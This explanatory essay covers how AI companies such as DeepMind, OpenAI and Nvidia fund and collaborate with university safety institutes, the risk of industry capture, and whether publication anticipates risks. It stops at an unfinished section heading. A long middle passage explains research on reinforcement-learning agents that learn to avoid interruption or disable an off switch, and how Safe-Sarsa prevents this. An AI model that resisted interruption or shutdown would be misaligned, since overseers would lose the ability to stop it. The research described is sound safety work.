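# How AI companies work with university institutes on safety and ethics, and whether open publication helps anticipate risks

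## The 2015 claim and the institutes behind it

AI companies, or labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They study the dangers of their products partly with outside help. They pay for university research, write papers with academics, let some outsiders test their models and publish part of what they learn. Supporters of these practices hope that with more people looking, problems will be noticed early and then fixed. It is unclear how often either has happened.

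In September 2015, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave an early public account of the company's work with academics. DeepMind was then a London firm of about 150 people, owned by Google. Kamal Ahmed of the BBC asked him to respond to the alarms that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had raised about AI. In the BBC's *Google’s Demis Hassabis*, he said that DeepMind engaged "very actively and openly" with academics at MIT, Cambridge and Oxford who were thinking about such concerns. He also said that people should debate the concerns at once, decades before AI was powerful enough to worry anyone, so that the answers would be ready.

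Any of these claims could be true without the others. A company can meet academics every week without publishing anything, and a debate that starts early may not settle anything. When Hassabis spoke of engaging openly "with our research", he could have meant that DeepMind's staff talked frankly with a few professors, or that they made their research public. Frank talk alone would help those professors but give nobody else anything to check.

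In the same interview Hassabis called it "much too early to think about regulation". He argued that nobody yet knew the right things to regulate, and that lawmakers had nothing as tangible as an embryo to say yes or no to. He wanted more empirical work first on how to build the goals of such systems and what values to give them. He expected that work to happen over the next decade and thought it would suggest what to put in a regulatory framework. Meanwhile, there was dialogue with officials, including the UK government, and Google was setting up an ethics committee to look at the company's work. So for the time being, no outside body could enforce the conclusions of the early debate he was asking for.

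Hassabis has since changed his advice. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) covers his July 2026 proposal for an industry-funded body, answerable to the US government, that would test the most advanced models before release and could coordinate a slowdown. Testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of entry to the US market. The proposal came a little under eleven years after the BBC interview, close to the decade he had allowed, but the "wake-up call" he cited was political. A month earlier, the US government had abruptly frozen Anthropic's most powerful models, with no established procedure for releasing them.

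### Which institutes he may have meant

Hassabis named three universities and no institute, so any list of the institutes behind his remark is an inference. The Royal Television Society dates his public lecture at the British Museum to 4 November 2015, and its *Will smart machines out-create us?* quotes him on "academic institutes such as MIT, UCL and Cambridge". He may simply have used "institutes" to mean universities. However, he told the BBC that the institutes were "thinking about this", meaning the ethics of AI, which is work done by particular groups within a university rather than by the whole university.

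The inference is safest for Oxford. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, initially for three years. One of its core subjects was existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential. Hassabis knew the group long before the interview. A photograph in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) shows him presenting at the institute's first AI conference, in January 2011. Bostrom's colleagues also passed round an early manuscript of his book *Superintelligence* there. In its review of 2016, the institute described weekly meetings and monthly seminars with DeepMind researchers on technical safety, alternating between Oxford and London. That review was written after the interview, so it is better evidence of how the relationship developed than of what Hassabis had in mind.

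The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. It had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Tom Ough's journalistic account, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, ranks it among the most ambitious and quirkiest academic institutes anywhere. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance (the rules and institutions that steer the technology), left the University of Oxford in 2021 and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute's farewell statement blamed "administrative headwinds". Sandberg, who worked there and warns that his history will not be unbiased, describes the bureaucracy more bluntly. He reports that staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small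 grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty might give a different account. Either way, a company that looks to outside academics for criticism can lose them for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Sandberg calls it a sibling of the Oxford institute, whose administrator became the Cambridge centre's founding executive director. According to the centre's *About us* page, its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, the month of the interview. DeepMind could not have been working with them for long, though it could have been talking to the founders and advisers.

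Cambridge's other centre on the subject, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, is an even worse fit because it was still only a plan. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's announcement, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), is dated 3 December 2015, and the centre opened the following year. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as Cambridge's partners. Hassabis cannot have counted the centre among the places his company already engaged with, though it soon became one of the main academic centres for studying the questions he had raised.

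Both Cambridge centres still exist and now belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. Its *Academic staff* page lists Sonja Amadae as director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Rachel Adams as executive director of the Leverhulme Centre. The Leverhulme Centre's founders planned for it to run for ten years, so its original term ends in 2026.

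The MIT institute is the hardest to identify. The obvious candidate is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark founded with Tallinn and others. It is independent of the university, although it held its launch in an MIT auditorium on 24 May 2014, according to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark 2014). DeepMind's founders knew of the institute because they had signed its open letter of January 2015, which called for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. But Hassabis may have had ordinary science in mind, because he had once done research at MIT himself and MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines has Google DeepMind among its industrial partners.

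The Future of Life Institute has grown since then, and its relations with the companies have changed. It now has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe, according to a note under Chita-Tegmark's *Happy Birthday, FLI!* (2015). The institute's *Our history* covers conferences in 2015 and 2017 that brought company researchers and academics together. It also covers an open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause on training any model larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then a few weeks old.

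DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026 to widen public discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The institute's first three essays deal with AI safety, economic policy and a "new utopianism", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The institute may contribute a good deal to the debate Hassabis called for in 2015, but it cannot replace engagement with independent academics because it is not independent of DeepMind, which set it up.

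### Safety, ethics and alignment

Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. Ethics research covers what AI systems ought to do and whom they affect, including questions of fairness, privacy and people's dependence on the technology. Cambridge roughly separates the two subjects. The Institute for Technology and Humanity assigns human extinction and the collapse of civilisation to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the "nature, ethics and impact" of AI to the Leverhulme Centre. The first centre also works on biological and environmental dangers, so its scope is broader than AI safety.

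Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. It is a large part of safety research but not all of it. For example, a model that gives a criminal working attack software on request enables harm by doing exactly what its user intended. Alignment also does not settle the ethical questions. A system for sorting job applications can do exactly what its developers want and still treat some applicants unfairly, because the developers never thought about them.

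In 2015 Hassabis was mostly worried about alignment, though he did not use the word. He told the BBC that he was concerned about unintended effects the builders might have missed, rather than people deliberately building systems to control weapons. He also raised the question of what values the machines should have, which is a question for ethics. By 2026 he was more worried about misuse than he had been. He told Axios that today's cyber capabilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present in open-source models within 18 months, out of any government's reach.

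### What a company can publish

Open publication means making findings available to anyone, and what a reader can do with them depends on what the company has released.

A paper describes a method and its results. Readers can follow the reasoning and look for mistakes, but they can repeat the work only if the paper gives enough detail and they have the computers for it. Data can mean the material a model was trained on or the questions its makers tested it on. Outsiders can check the training material for private information or unbalanced samples, and they can use the questions to give another model the same test. Code is the program that trains, runs or tests a model.

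Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, study its inner workings and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The company cannot take the weights back. A report on a model, which companies often call a system card or model card, reveals much less. In it, the company describes what the model can do, which tests its staff ran and what went wrong, and readers mostly have to trust the company's account.

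This is why Hassabis could speak warmly of openness in 2015 and warn about open-source models in 2026 without contradicting himself. The 2015 remark was about research, most naturally read as papers, while the later warning was about model weights. A general argument for or against "openness" is hard to assess unless it is clear which of the two it covers.

### From a warning to a result

Anticipating a risk means describing it in checkable terms before it appears in a deployed system. Hawking's remark to the BBC that AI could "end mankind" does not qualify, whatever its merits, because it gives no mechanism to look for in a particular machine.

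A 2016 paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, comes much closer. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote it about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. If an operator keeps stopping such a program halfway through a task, it can lose reward and may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong explored a method that lets overseers interrupt certain reinforcement learning programs repeatedly without the programs learning from the interruptions. Researchers can test this by building a program, interrupting it and seeing what it learns.

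A description like that protects nobody by itself. For published research to prevent harm, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody describes the risk.
2. The description reaches people who can act on it.
3. Those people act.
4. They act in time.

Acting on a warning can be easy in a very small group. Sandberg recalls that in early 2020 the Oxford institute's biosafety team noticed a new coronavirus outbreak and told colleagues in the same crowded offices to prepare to work from home. With AI, the person who describes a risk may be a philosopher in Oxford, while the people who can act on it are engineers at a company or officials in another country, who may have commercial or political reasons to wait.

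The steps also need different evidence. A dated text is enough for a description. Reach takes more than a count of citations, since the readers who matter are the few who decide how to train a model or whether to release it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* did well on reach. The Future of Humanity Institute counted over a hundred media articles that mentioned it, and both Hassabis and Legg pinned tweets about it. But a pinned tweet is no evidence that any team at DeepMind changed how it trained anything. Evidence of change would require an altered training method, a new test, a delayed release or a law, and some reason to think that the warning led to it. Success is also hard to prove, because if people heed a warning and the harm never comes, the result looks much the same as a false alarm.

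Whether anyone acted in time depends on how fast the technology moves, and Hassabis now expects it to move much faster than he did in 2015. In November of that year he told an audience that human-level machines were at least a few more decades away, according to Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet*. In July 2026 he told Axios that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and Legg puts the chance of a "minimal" version by 2028 at 50 per cent. These forecasts could also be wrong, but the cyber risks, which Hassabis calls "warning shots", are already here. They came less than eleven years after he told the BBC that there were decades in which to prepare, so a safeguard timed to the 2015 estimate could have arrived too late.

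## Company money in university research

When Hassabis told the BBC about his company's contacts at Oxford, Google was already paying for research there. Mogg reports in *AI research* that Hassabis announced a partnership with the university in 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind. Google contributed a sizeable sum towards joint research on language understanding and image recognition with the computer science and engineering departments. The partnership also included student internships, lectures and workshops. The money therefore went to people who were building AI. The philosophers at the Future of Humanity Institute who worried about AI belonged to a different faculty.

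A company that pays for university research may gain a lot of influence over it or very little, depending largely on who picks the projects, who owns the results and what happens when the money ends. The fear is industry capture, in which companies use funding or jobs to shape the questions researchers ask or the conclusions they reach.

### Who paid for the institutes of 2015

The institutes Hassabis may have had in mind got their money largely from foundations and private donors. The Leverhulme Trust, a charitable foundation, provided the £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge. Elon Musk gave most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants. Jaan Tallinn supported both that institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers with such backers could criticise DeepMind without risking their salaries.

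Some of the donors had money in the industry, though. Musk and Tallinn had both invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. An investor might prefer research that makes his company look safe, so a university that takes an investor's money instead of a company's could still face much the same risk. There is little sign of that with Musk, who has publicly warned about AI.

Foundations have also funded AI developers directly. Open Philanthropy argued in *OpenAI general support* that a philanthropic body "separate from academia, industry, and government" might be well placed to reduce the risks of AI. The grant went to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit and spent most of its effort advancing the technology.

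### Gifts, students and chairs

An unrestricted gift gives a company the least control over the research. The university promises no particular results in return, so its staff choose the projects and normally own what they produce. The company cannot demand its money back if it dislikes a paper, but it can decline to give again, and a group that has used a gift to hire people has good reason to worry about losing the funding.

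Sponsoring doctoral students works in much the same way. The student and the supervisor choose the topic, usually within a field the sponsor has agreed to support. If the money stops early, the student is likely to suffer most, because a doctorate takes several years and has little value unfinished.

Google funds the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, which Cambridge created in 2022, through both a grant and a research agreement. According to ITPro's *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI*, the multi-year deal includes an "unrestricted" grant that supports research and funds doctorates for students from under-represented groups. The joint work covers "areas of shared interest", including climate, healthcare, robotics, and AI ethics and safety. The list is broad, and nothing in it suggests that Google dictates what researchers do within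 those areas. But a study of Google's market power, for example, might not be a shared interest, and the researchers would then have to use the unrestricted grant or find another sponsor.

Google was the centre's first funding partner. The centre shares the Institute for Technology and Humanity with Cambridge's two older centres, but this does not mean that either of them has taken Google's money.

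A company can also fund a professorship. If it gives the capital at the start, the university can pay for the post from the investment returns, and the post may outlast the company's interest in the subject. The donor has most influence at the beginning, when it agrees on the field with the university. The university then appoints the professor, who chooses what to study. Google has funded a DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. The post bears the company's name, but its holder has much more job security than a researcher on a short grant.

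Facebook went further and funded a whole institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. An institute has more salaries to pay than a chair does, so losing a sponsor's money can hurt it more. The subject also matters, because a sponsor will probably want the work of a machine learning professor, whereas an ethicist may conclude that the sponsor should stop doing something profitable. Even if the sponsor never interferes, outsiders will wonder whether the institute avoided such a conclusion.

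### Research agreements

Under a research agreement, the company helps choose the work. Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education* describes a five-year collaboration that began in March 2025. Oxford researchers who work on joint projects with OpenAI can receive grants through NextGenAI, a consortium of the company and 15 research institutions.

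A researcher who wants one of these grants therefore needs OpenAI as a partner. The company can keep a project it dislikes from getting a grant by declining to take part. The university named health and climate change as promising areas. A study of how ChatGPT misleads its users might also qualify, but only if someone at OpenAI wanted to work on it.

The deal covers much more than research. Oxford planned to give ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for universities, to 3,000 academics and staff after a pilot with 500 users. The Bodleian, the university's main library, is digitising 3,500 dissertations dating from 1498 to 1884 in a pilot project with OpenAI. The company gains customers as well as collaborators, and if the partnership ends after five years, Oxford will have to replace tools its staff are used to.

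The contract for this kind of joint work has to settle who owns the results. It may also specify whether the company can read a paper before publication or delay it, which matters more for safety research than ownership does.

### The Alignment Project

A pooled fund puts another organisation between the companies and the researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, launched one called the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined, the total had passed £27 million.

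The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about 21 per cent of the fund and nearly half of the new money. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also backers, but the government gave no figures for them, so the companies' combined share is probably higher. The other backers include public research funders in the UK, Canada and Australia, and philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences.

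The first round supports 60 projects in eight countries, with an average grant of roughly £450,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* explains how the institute selects proposals. Staff check eligibility and then judge short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks developing a full application with a researcher, called a research sponsor. The sponsor does not sit on the panel that then assesses the application, because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal may argue for it. A selection board makes the final decision.

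The rules leave the companies some influence. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the government may attach their own terms to a grant. Under one of the general criteria, applicants are also asked to consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs". That is reasonable for a fund that wants people to use its results, but it could disadvantage a proposal whose findings would be useful mainly to the companies' critics.

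OpenAI denies having any influence over the selection. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's $7.5 million grant as a way to fund more of the good projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timetable supports this account. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so applicants are unlikely to have shaped their proposals to please it. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were backers from the launch, so the timetable is not evidence that they had no influence, though they may also have kept out of the selection.

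The UK AI Security Institute lists seven advisers who help to set the fund's direction. They are mostly university researchers, along with the head of the non-profit Redwood Research and a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. One adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. Advising on direction is a different job from scoring proposals, and the fund's rules call for assessors to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Still, people outside companies can have conflicts too, because in a small field those best placed to advise a fund often need funding for their own projects.

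LawZero's project is also evidence against a crude version of the capture argument, because a fund with money from OpenAI and Anthropic is supporting work on a rather different kind of AI. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own. AI companies, by contrast, have put much of their recent effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

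Two other grants are further from any company's product. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI, partly to design rules for systems already in use. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, in the hope that developers could better predict what kind of model it will produce. The institute chose these three projects to show the range of its portfolio, so they may not be typical.

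Recipients own what they invent, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the Alignment Project receives a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use the results and may pass that licence on. On a plain reading, it could pass the licence to the companies in the coalition, which would then get new safety methods for free. There is a good argument for allowing this, because a method that the companies cannot use will not make their models safer. The terms differ for start-ups, which may receive venture capital in return for a stake in the business. Limits on publication also vary with the source of the money, and the funders settle them case by case.

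The grants offer little long-term security. The institute recommended projects of between six months and two years, which is too short for a whole doctorate. It normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones. If a team cannot finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. The agreement also ends if the lead applicant moves to another university.

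Researchers also cannot count on being able to apply again. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. By August, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute had closed applications and thought it "unlikely" that it would run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change, so there are no grounds for blaming the companies.

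The government institute that runs the fund also has links with the industry. It has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it advertises "priority access to top models", which only the companies can provide. Its staff therefore have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the firms. Under the published rules, however, no single company can decide which projects the fund as a whole supports, so the fund offers more protection than a direct agreement with one company.

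### Nvidia's computing time

Cash pays for salaries, but research on large models also needs compute, meaning time on specialised chips in data centres. A company that donates compute has more control over how researchers use the donation than a company that gives cash, because researchers cannot use compute to hire a philosopher or interview the people an AI system has harmed.

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, whose chips AI companies use to train many of their models, pledged $250 million of compute to British safety research, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Researchers are to receive $50 million of compute a year for five years. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant in February, the pledge is worth about £187 million, nearly seven times as much as the Alignment Project. This comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's contribution, because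 Nvidia valued the donated compute itself and providing it may cost the company less.

Most of the compute is for the wider British research community. NVIDIA has set aside an unspecified share for Imperial College London and two new laboratories: the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford, and the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, led by University College London. All of it must go to research on the safety and security of "agentic" AI systems, which carry out tasks on their own. The subject is pressing after the past year's incidents with AI agents, but the restriction excludes much ethics research, including most work on fairness.

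Most of the terms that would show how much say Nvidia keeps are missing. The providers, technical design and commercial terms are still to be agreed. The announcement does not cover who will pick the projects, who will own the results or what will happen after five years. A week later, Imperial had not said which departments or projects would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in the college's student newspaper. These gaps may exist only because the pledge is so new.

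Nvidia's published terms suit its business. Researchers will get their compute through British companies in Nvidia's network of cloud partners, so the donation will support firms that deal in its technology. Some of the research will use Nvidia's OpenShell, a program for running AI agents securely. If researchers find a security flaw in OpenShell, its users will be safer and Nvidia will have a better product. That would be a good outcome, but the researchers will have had less time to look for flaws in a rival's software or to ask whether companies should deploy such agents at all.

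### Dependence and bias

It is much easier to show that academics depend on companies than to show that the money changes their conclusions. Grants, acknowledgements and compute bills are evidence of dependence, but establishing bias requires working out what the researchers would have concluded without the money.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) make the best-known case for worrying about capture in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares how the largest technology companies behave now with the well-studied behaviour of cigarette makers. They argue that both industries have used research funding to look socially responsible and to influence events and decisions at the universities they fund. They also argue that the money can steer individual scientists' plans and help companies find receptive academics to use later.

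The last of these mechanisms does not require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose a company funds 20 researchers, and five of them sincerely believe that new regulation would be a mistake. The company can renew those five grants, invite the same five to its conferences and recommend them to journalists. This shifts the public debate in the company's favour, even though none of them has changed an opinion for money. A study that measured only whether researchers changed their minds after taking a grant would not detect this effect.

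The analogy is weaker as proof that this has happened in AI. It shows that the companies have the means, and that another industry with similar means misused them. Scientists could eventually compare industry-funded researchers' conclusions about smoking with what turned out to be true about cancer. Many questions in AI ethics have no such answer, so it is harder to say which conclusions the money has distorted. Abdalla and Abdalla want universities to discuss whether to accept company money and on what conditions, and their abstract does not call for a ban.

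Later work has concentrated on counting papers with industry ties. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites an earlier study of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading AI journals, which found that 59 per cent had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. A paper with ten authors counts towards that figure even if only one of them had such ties, and the figure doesn't show whether those papers were more favourable to the companies than the other 41 per cent.

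The 2025 paper uses authors' funding acknowledgements to examine how AI papers cite one another. According to its full title, papers with Big Tech funding have more impact, are more insular in what they cite and rely more on recent work. None of this is direct evidence of slanted conclusions. Companies may fund strong groups, whose papers would attract more citations anyway. Research on large language models is also young, and the companies wrote much of it, so anyone who works on the subject will cite recent papers from industry.

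Insular citation could still make risks harder to anticipate. Researchers who mostly read recent work from their own circle may miss a warning from a philosopher or a sociologist, or one from 15 years ago. Citation counts alone cannot show whether this has happened.

To test for bias better, researchers could take one narrow question, such as how often a particular safeguard fails, and compare the answers in company-funded and independent studies. They could also follow the same academics before and after their first company grant. The 41 teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund could serve as a rough comparison group for those it did. Reviewers presumably preferred the stronger proposals, so the two groups differed somewhat from the start. Still, it would be useful to know whether the funded teams went on to avoid awkward subjects that the unfunded teams took up.

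Bias can also enter through the choice of subject, even if every paper is honest. The Alignment Project accepts work on data privacy only if it has a link to safety and security risks. A government body wrote that rule, and it is reasonable for an alignment fund to support only alignment work. But if companies and governments both prefer safety to ethics, ethicists will have fewer sources of funding, and fewer people will look for the harms they study.

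Defenders of company money reply that companies can fund research without controlling it. They have a fair point, since a professor in an endowed chair is hard to punish, and the Alignment Project has separate reviewers and lets recipients own their work. OpenAI also argues that it needs independent teams because they can test assumptions and pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. This argument is self-serving but may well be true. It would be more convincing if the companies published their funding contracts, so that readers could check how much control the companies had kept.

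A more practical reply is that academics could not study large models without help. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that requires the most advanced models and a lot of compute. Critics of the companies also recognise this difficulty. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, and that universities find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or contest the systems scientists now rely on. They want universities to judge the quality of research, keep track of where knowledge comes from and act as a counterweight to private interests, rather than compete at the frontier.

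That division of labour is sensible, but universities still depend on the companies. To check a claim about a large model, academics usually have to run the model, which requires access and compute. A company can let them publish whatever they find and still determine, through what it donates, which claims they are able to check.

One way out would be to develop AI that needs less compute. This was part of the case for BOLD, a lab that aims to find more efficient and open ways to build AI because the UK cannot outspend the largest technology companies. UKRI, the state research funder, started the lab with about £8 million and made further funding depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. That autumn, BOLD also became a named beneficiary of Nvidia's pledge. The extra compute may let its researchers test their ideas properly, but it could also draw them back to the compute-intensive methods they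 set out to replace.

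## Joint research and movement of staff

A contract can settle who pays for research and who owns it, but much of what a company and a university institute learn from each other comes through staff working together or moving between them. When an engineer and a philosopher write a paper together, the engineer learns what worries the philosopher, and the philosopher learns which of those worries an engineer can do something about. Similar exchanges happen when staff from both places attend the same seminar, when a company researcher teaches a university course or holds a second post there, and when an academic takes a job at the company. All of these can bring a warning to the people who train the models, who might not read it in a published paper. Hiring has the drawback of taking somebody out of the university, which the other arrangements mostly avoid.

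### Safely Interruptible Agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a joint paper by Orseau and Armstrong, begins with a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. The robot receives 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But it rains half the time, and then an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives nothing. Trying to fetch a box therefore yields about 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot will learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that, because its learning process treats the operator's interruptions as part of the outdoor environment, like the rain.

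A robot that stays indoors is only a nuisance, but a program with more options might learn to disable the off button. A robot could also learn to try to get itself stopped. If the operator always set it down beside a pile of unsorted boxes, it might misbehave so that the operator would come.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted learning methods that develop neither habit, and they call such methods safely interruptible. In their definition, the designers' rule gives a probability, I, that the current situation calls for an interruption. A second number, θ, limits how often the program obeys, so at each step it follows the forced behaviour with probability θ × I and otherwise follows its own policy for choosing actions. The method is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any forced behaviour, some schedule can raise θ towards 1 while the program's own policy still becomes as good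 as possible at the original task. The policy is judged on the assumption that no further interruptions will come.

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the program a reward to compensate for an interruption. In the 2016 paper, the interruption temporarily takes over the program's behaviour, so that the program seems to have chosen the forced action itself. Armstrong told the Future of Humanity Institute that simply deleting the interrupted episodes from the training record changes a program's behaviour "in unfortunate ways".

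Taking over the program's behaviour is only part of the solution, because with some learning methods the interruptions still affect what the program learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an environment of two rooms. In room 1, the program can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or move to room 2 and earn 1. It can then keep earning 1 per step, but in room 2 an operator may force it to take an action that earns 0. The value of a reward halves with each step of delay.

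Without interruptions, a program that always takes the reward of 1 collects 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, for a total of 2. Staying in room 1 is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. But if the operator steps in on at least half of the visits to room 2, moving there is worth at most 1.75. A program that counts interruptions as part of the task will therefore stay in room 1, where nobody interrupts it.

Suppose a program has already learned the uninterrupted values. It moves to room 2 and earns 1, and then the operator steps in. The program updates its estimate of the move's value by adding the reward of 1 to half the value of a next action. The result depends on whether the learning method counts the best action in room 2, which is worth 2, or the forced action, which is worth 1. The forced action earns nothing now, but the program can still collect the 2 afterwards, and half of that counts towards the action's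 value.

| Learning method | Next action it counts | New evidence on the value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | The one the program actually took, which the operator forced | 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe-Sarsa | One drawn from the program's own policy | Usually 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 |

With Q-learning, a standard method, the estimate stays at 2 and the program keeps going to room 2, however often the operator steps in. With Sarsa, also a standard method, every interruption lowers the estimate. If the operator steps in half the time, the evidence averages 1.75, which is less than staying in room 1 is worth, and the program learns to avoid room 2. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with Safe-Sarsa, in which the program still obeys the operator but learns as though it had made its own choice. The table has "usually" because a learning program sometimes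 tries an action at random.

### What each author brought and what the result leaves open

Orseau told the institute that Armstrong's creativity, critical thinking and technical skills had been essential, and Armstrong called Orseau a brilliant researcher. Press notices usually praise collaborators, so the paper's references are a better guide to what each man contributed. Armstrong had already written about making a program indifferent to changes in its goals. Orseau had published on the mathematical limits of idealised learning agents, and the paper's longest proof concerns an agent of that kind, which is too demanding for any real computer to run. Armstrong, at Oxford, probably brought the problem and Orseau, at DeepMind, much of the mathematics, though they may have divided the work differently.

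Philosophers including Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligent machine might resist being switched off because it would lose reward. Orseau and Armstrong offer their idealised agent as a counterexample, since it learns to behave optimally in a very wide class of environments but does not learn to prevent interruptions. The Future of Humanity Institute had more practical uses in mind. For instance, engineers training a Mars rover on Earth might keep stopping it and carrying it back to its starting point. They would not want it to learn to rely on this, because nobody will be there to do it on Mars.

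The guarantee assumes that the designers have given the program the correct reward, which is often the harder problem. It applies only in the long run, so interruptions can still distort what the program does in the meantime. The operator also cannot rely on the off button early in training, because θ has to start below 1 to leave the program room to explore. For Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, the proofs further require the program to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which a real robot working near a cliff cannot do.

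The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether every learning method can easily gain the property, and they name policy search, which adjusts a program's behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action. Companies now commonly use methods from that family to train chatbots and agents, so the result may not cover those systems. Researchers have since tested directly how such models respond to shutdown. Scheduled interruptions are another gap. If operators switch a robot off at two every morning, they want it to finish or put down what it is carrying beforehand, but a program that acts as though it will never be interrupted has no incentive to do so.

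The collaboration still gave other researchers a definition that was public and precise enough to build on. Within about a year, they had extended the idea to several programs learning side by side, where safe interruption requires further conditions.

### Seminars, teaching and double affiliations

Orseau was also working with Jan Leike, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, when the institute announced its monthly seminars with DeepMind. Orseau and Leike's paper on Thompson sampling, a way of choosing actions under uncertainty, won the best student paper award at the conference where Orseau and Armstrong presented theirs. People who meet every month can raise a concern long before it is ready for a journal and hear at once why an engineer thinks it is mistaken. But outsiders can't check what was discussed unless somebody publishes notes.

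In DeepMind's own account of its academic ties, *Our collaborations with academia to advance the field of AI*, Hassabis (2017) recalls that when he was a student in the 1990s, industries such as finance benefited from university research but rarely shared their own advances. He wanted DeepMind to do better. By January 2017, it had published over 100 peer-reviewed papers. That month, its staff began teaching a master's-level course on advanced machine learning at University College London and helping to run one on language processing at Oxford, so both courses taught students how to build AI systems. DeepMind also sponsored several university labs and their doctoral students, who could pursue their own priorities.

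Some DeepMind staff also held posts at universities, including Oxford, Cambridge and MIT. Hassabis had named these three universities to the BBC 16 months earlier, which suggests that part of DeepMind's engagement with them may have been its own employees spending some of their time there.

Safety and ethics appear only in the last sentence of the 2017 statement, among the subjects on which companies and academics should share knowledge. Hassabis mentions neither the Oxford seminars nor the paper on interruptions. The post is short and mainly about machine learning, but it makes DeepMind's links with people who built AI look much broader than its links with people who studied the dangers.

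When an academic also works part-time for a company, both employers can benefit. The university gets a teacher who knows what the newest systems do, and the company gets someone who hears criticism from colleagues it does not employ. But the two employers' interests can conflict. The academic may know about a fault in a model and be unable to mention it in a lecture, and the students cannot tell that it has been left out.

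### Academics who join companies

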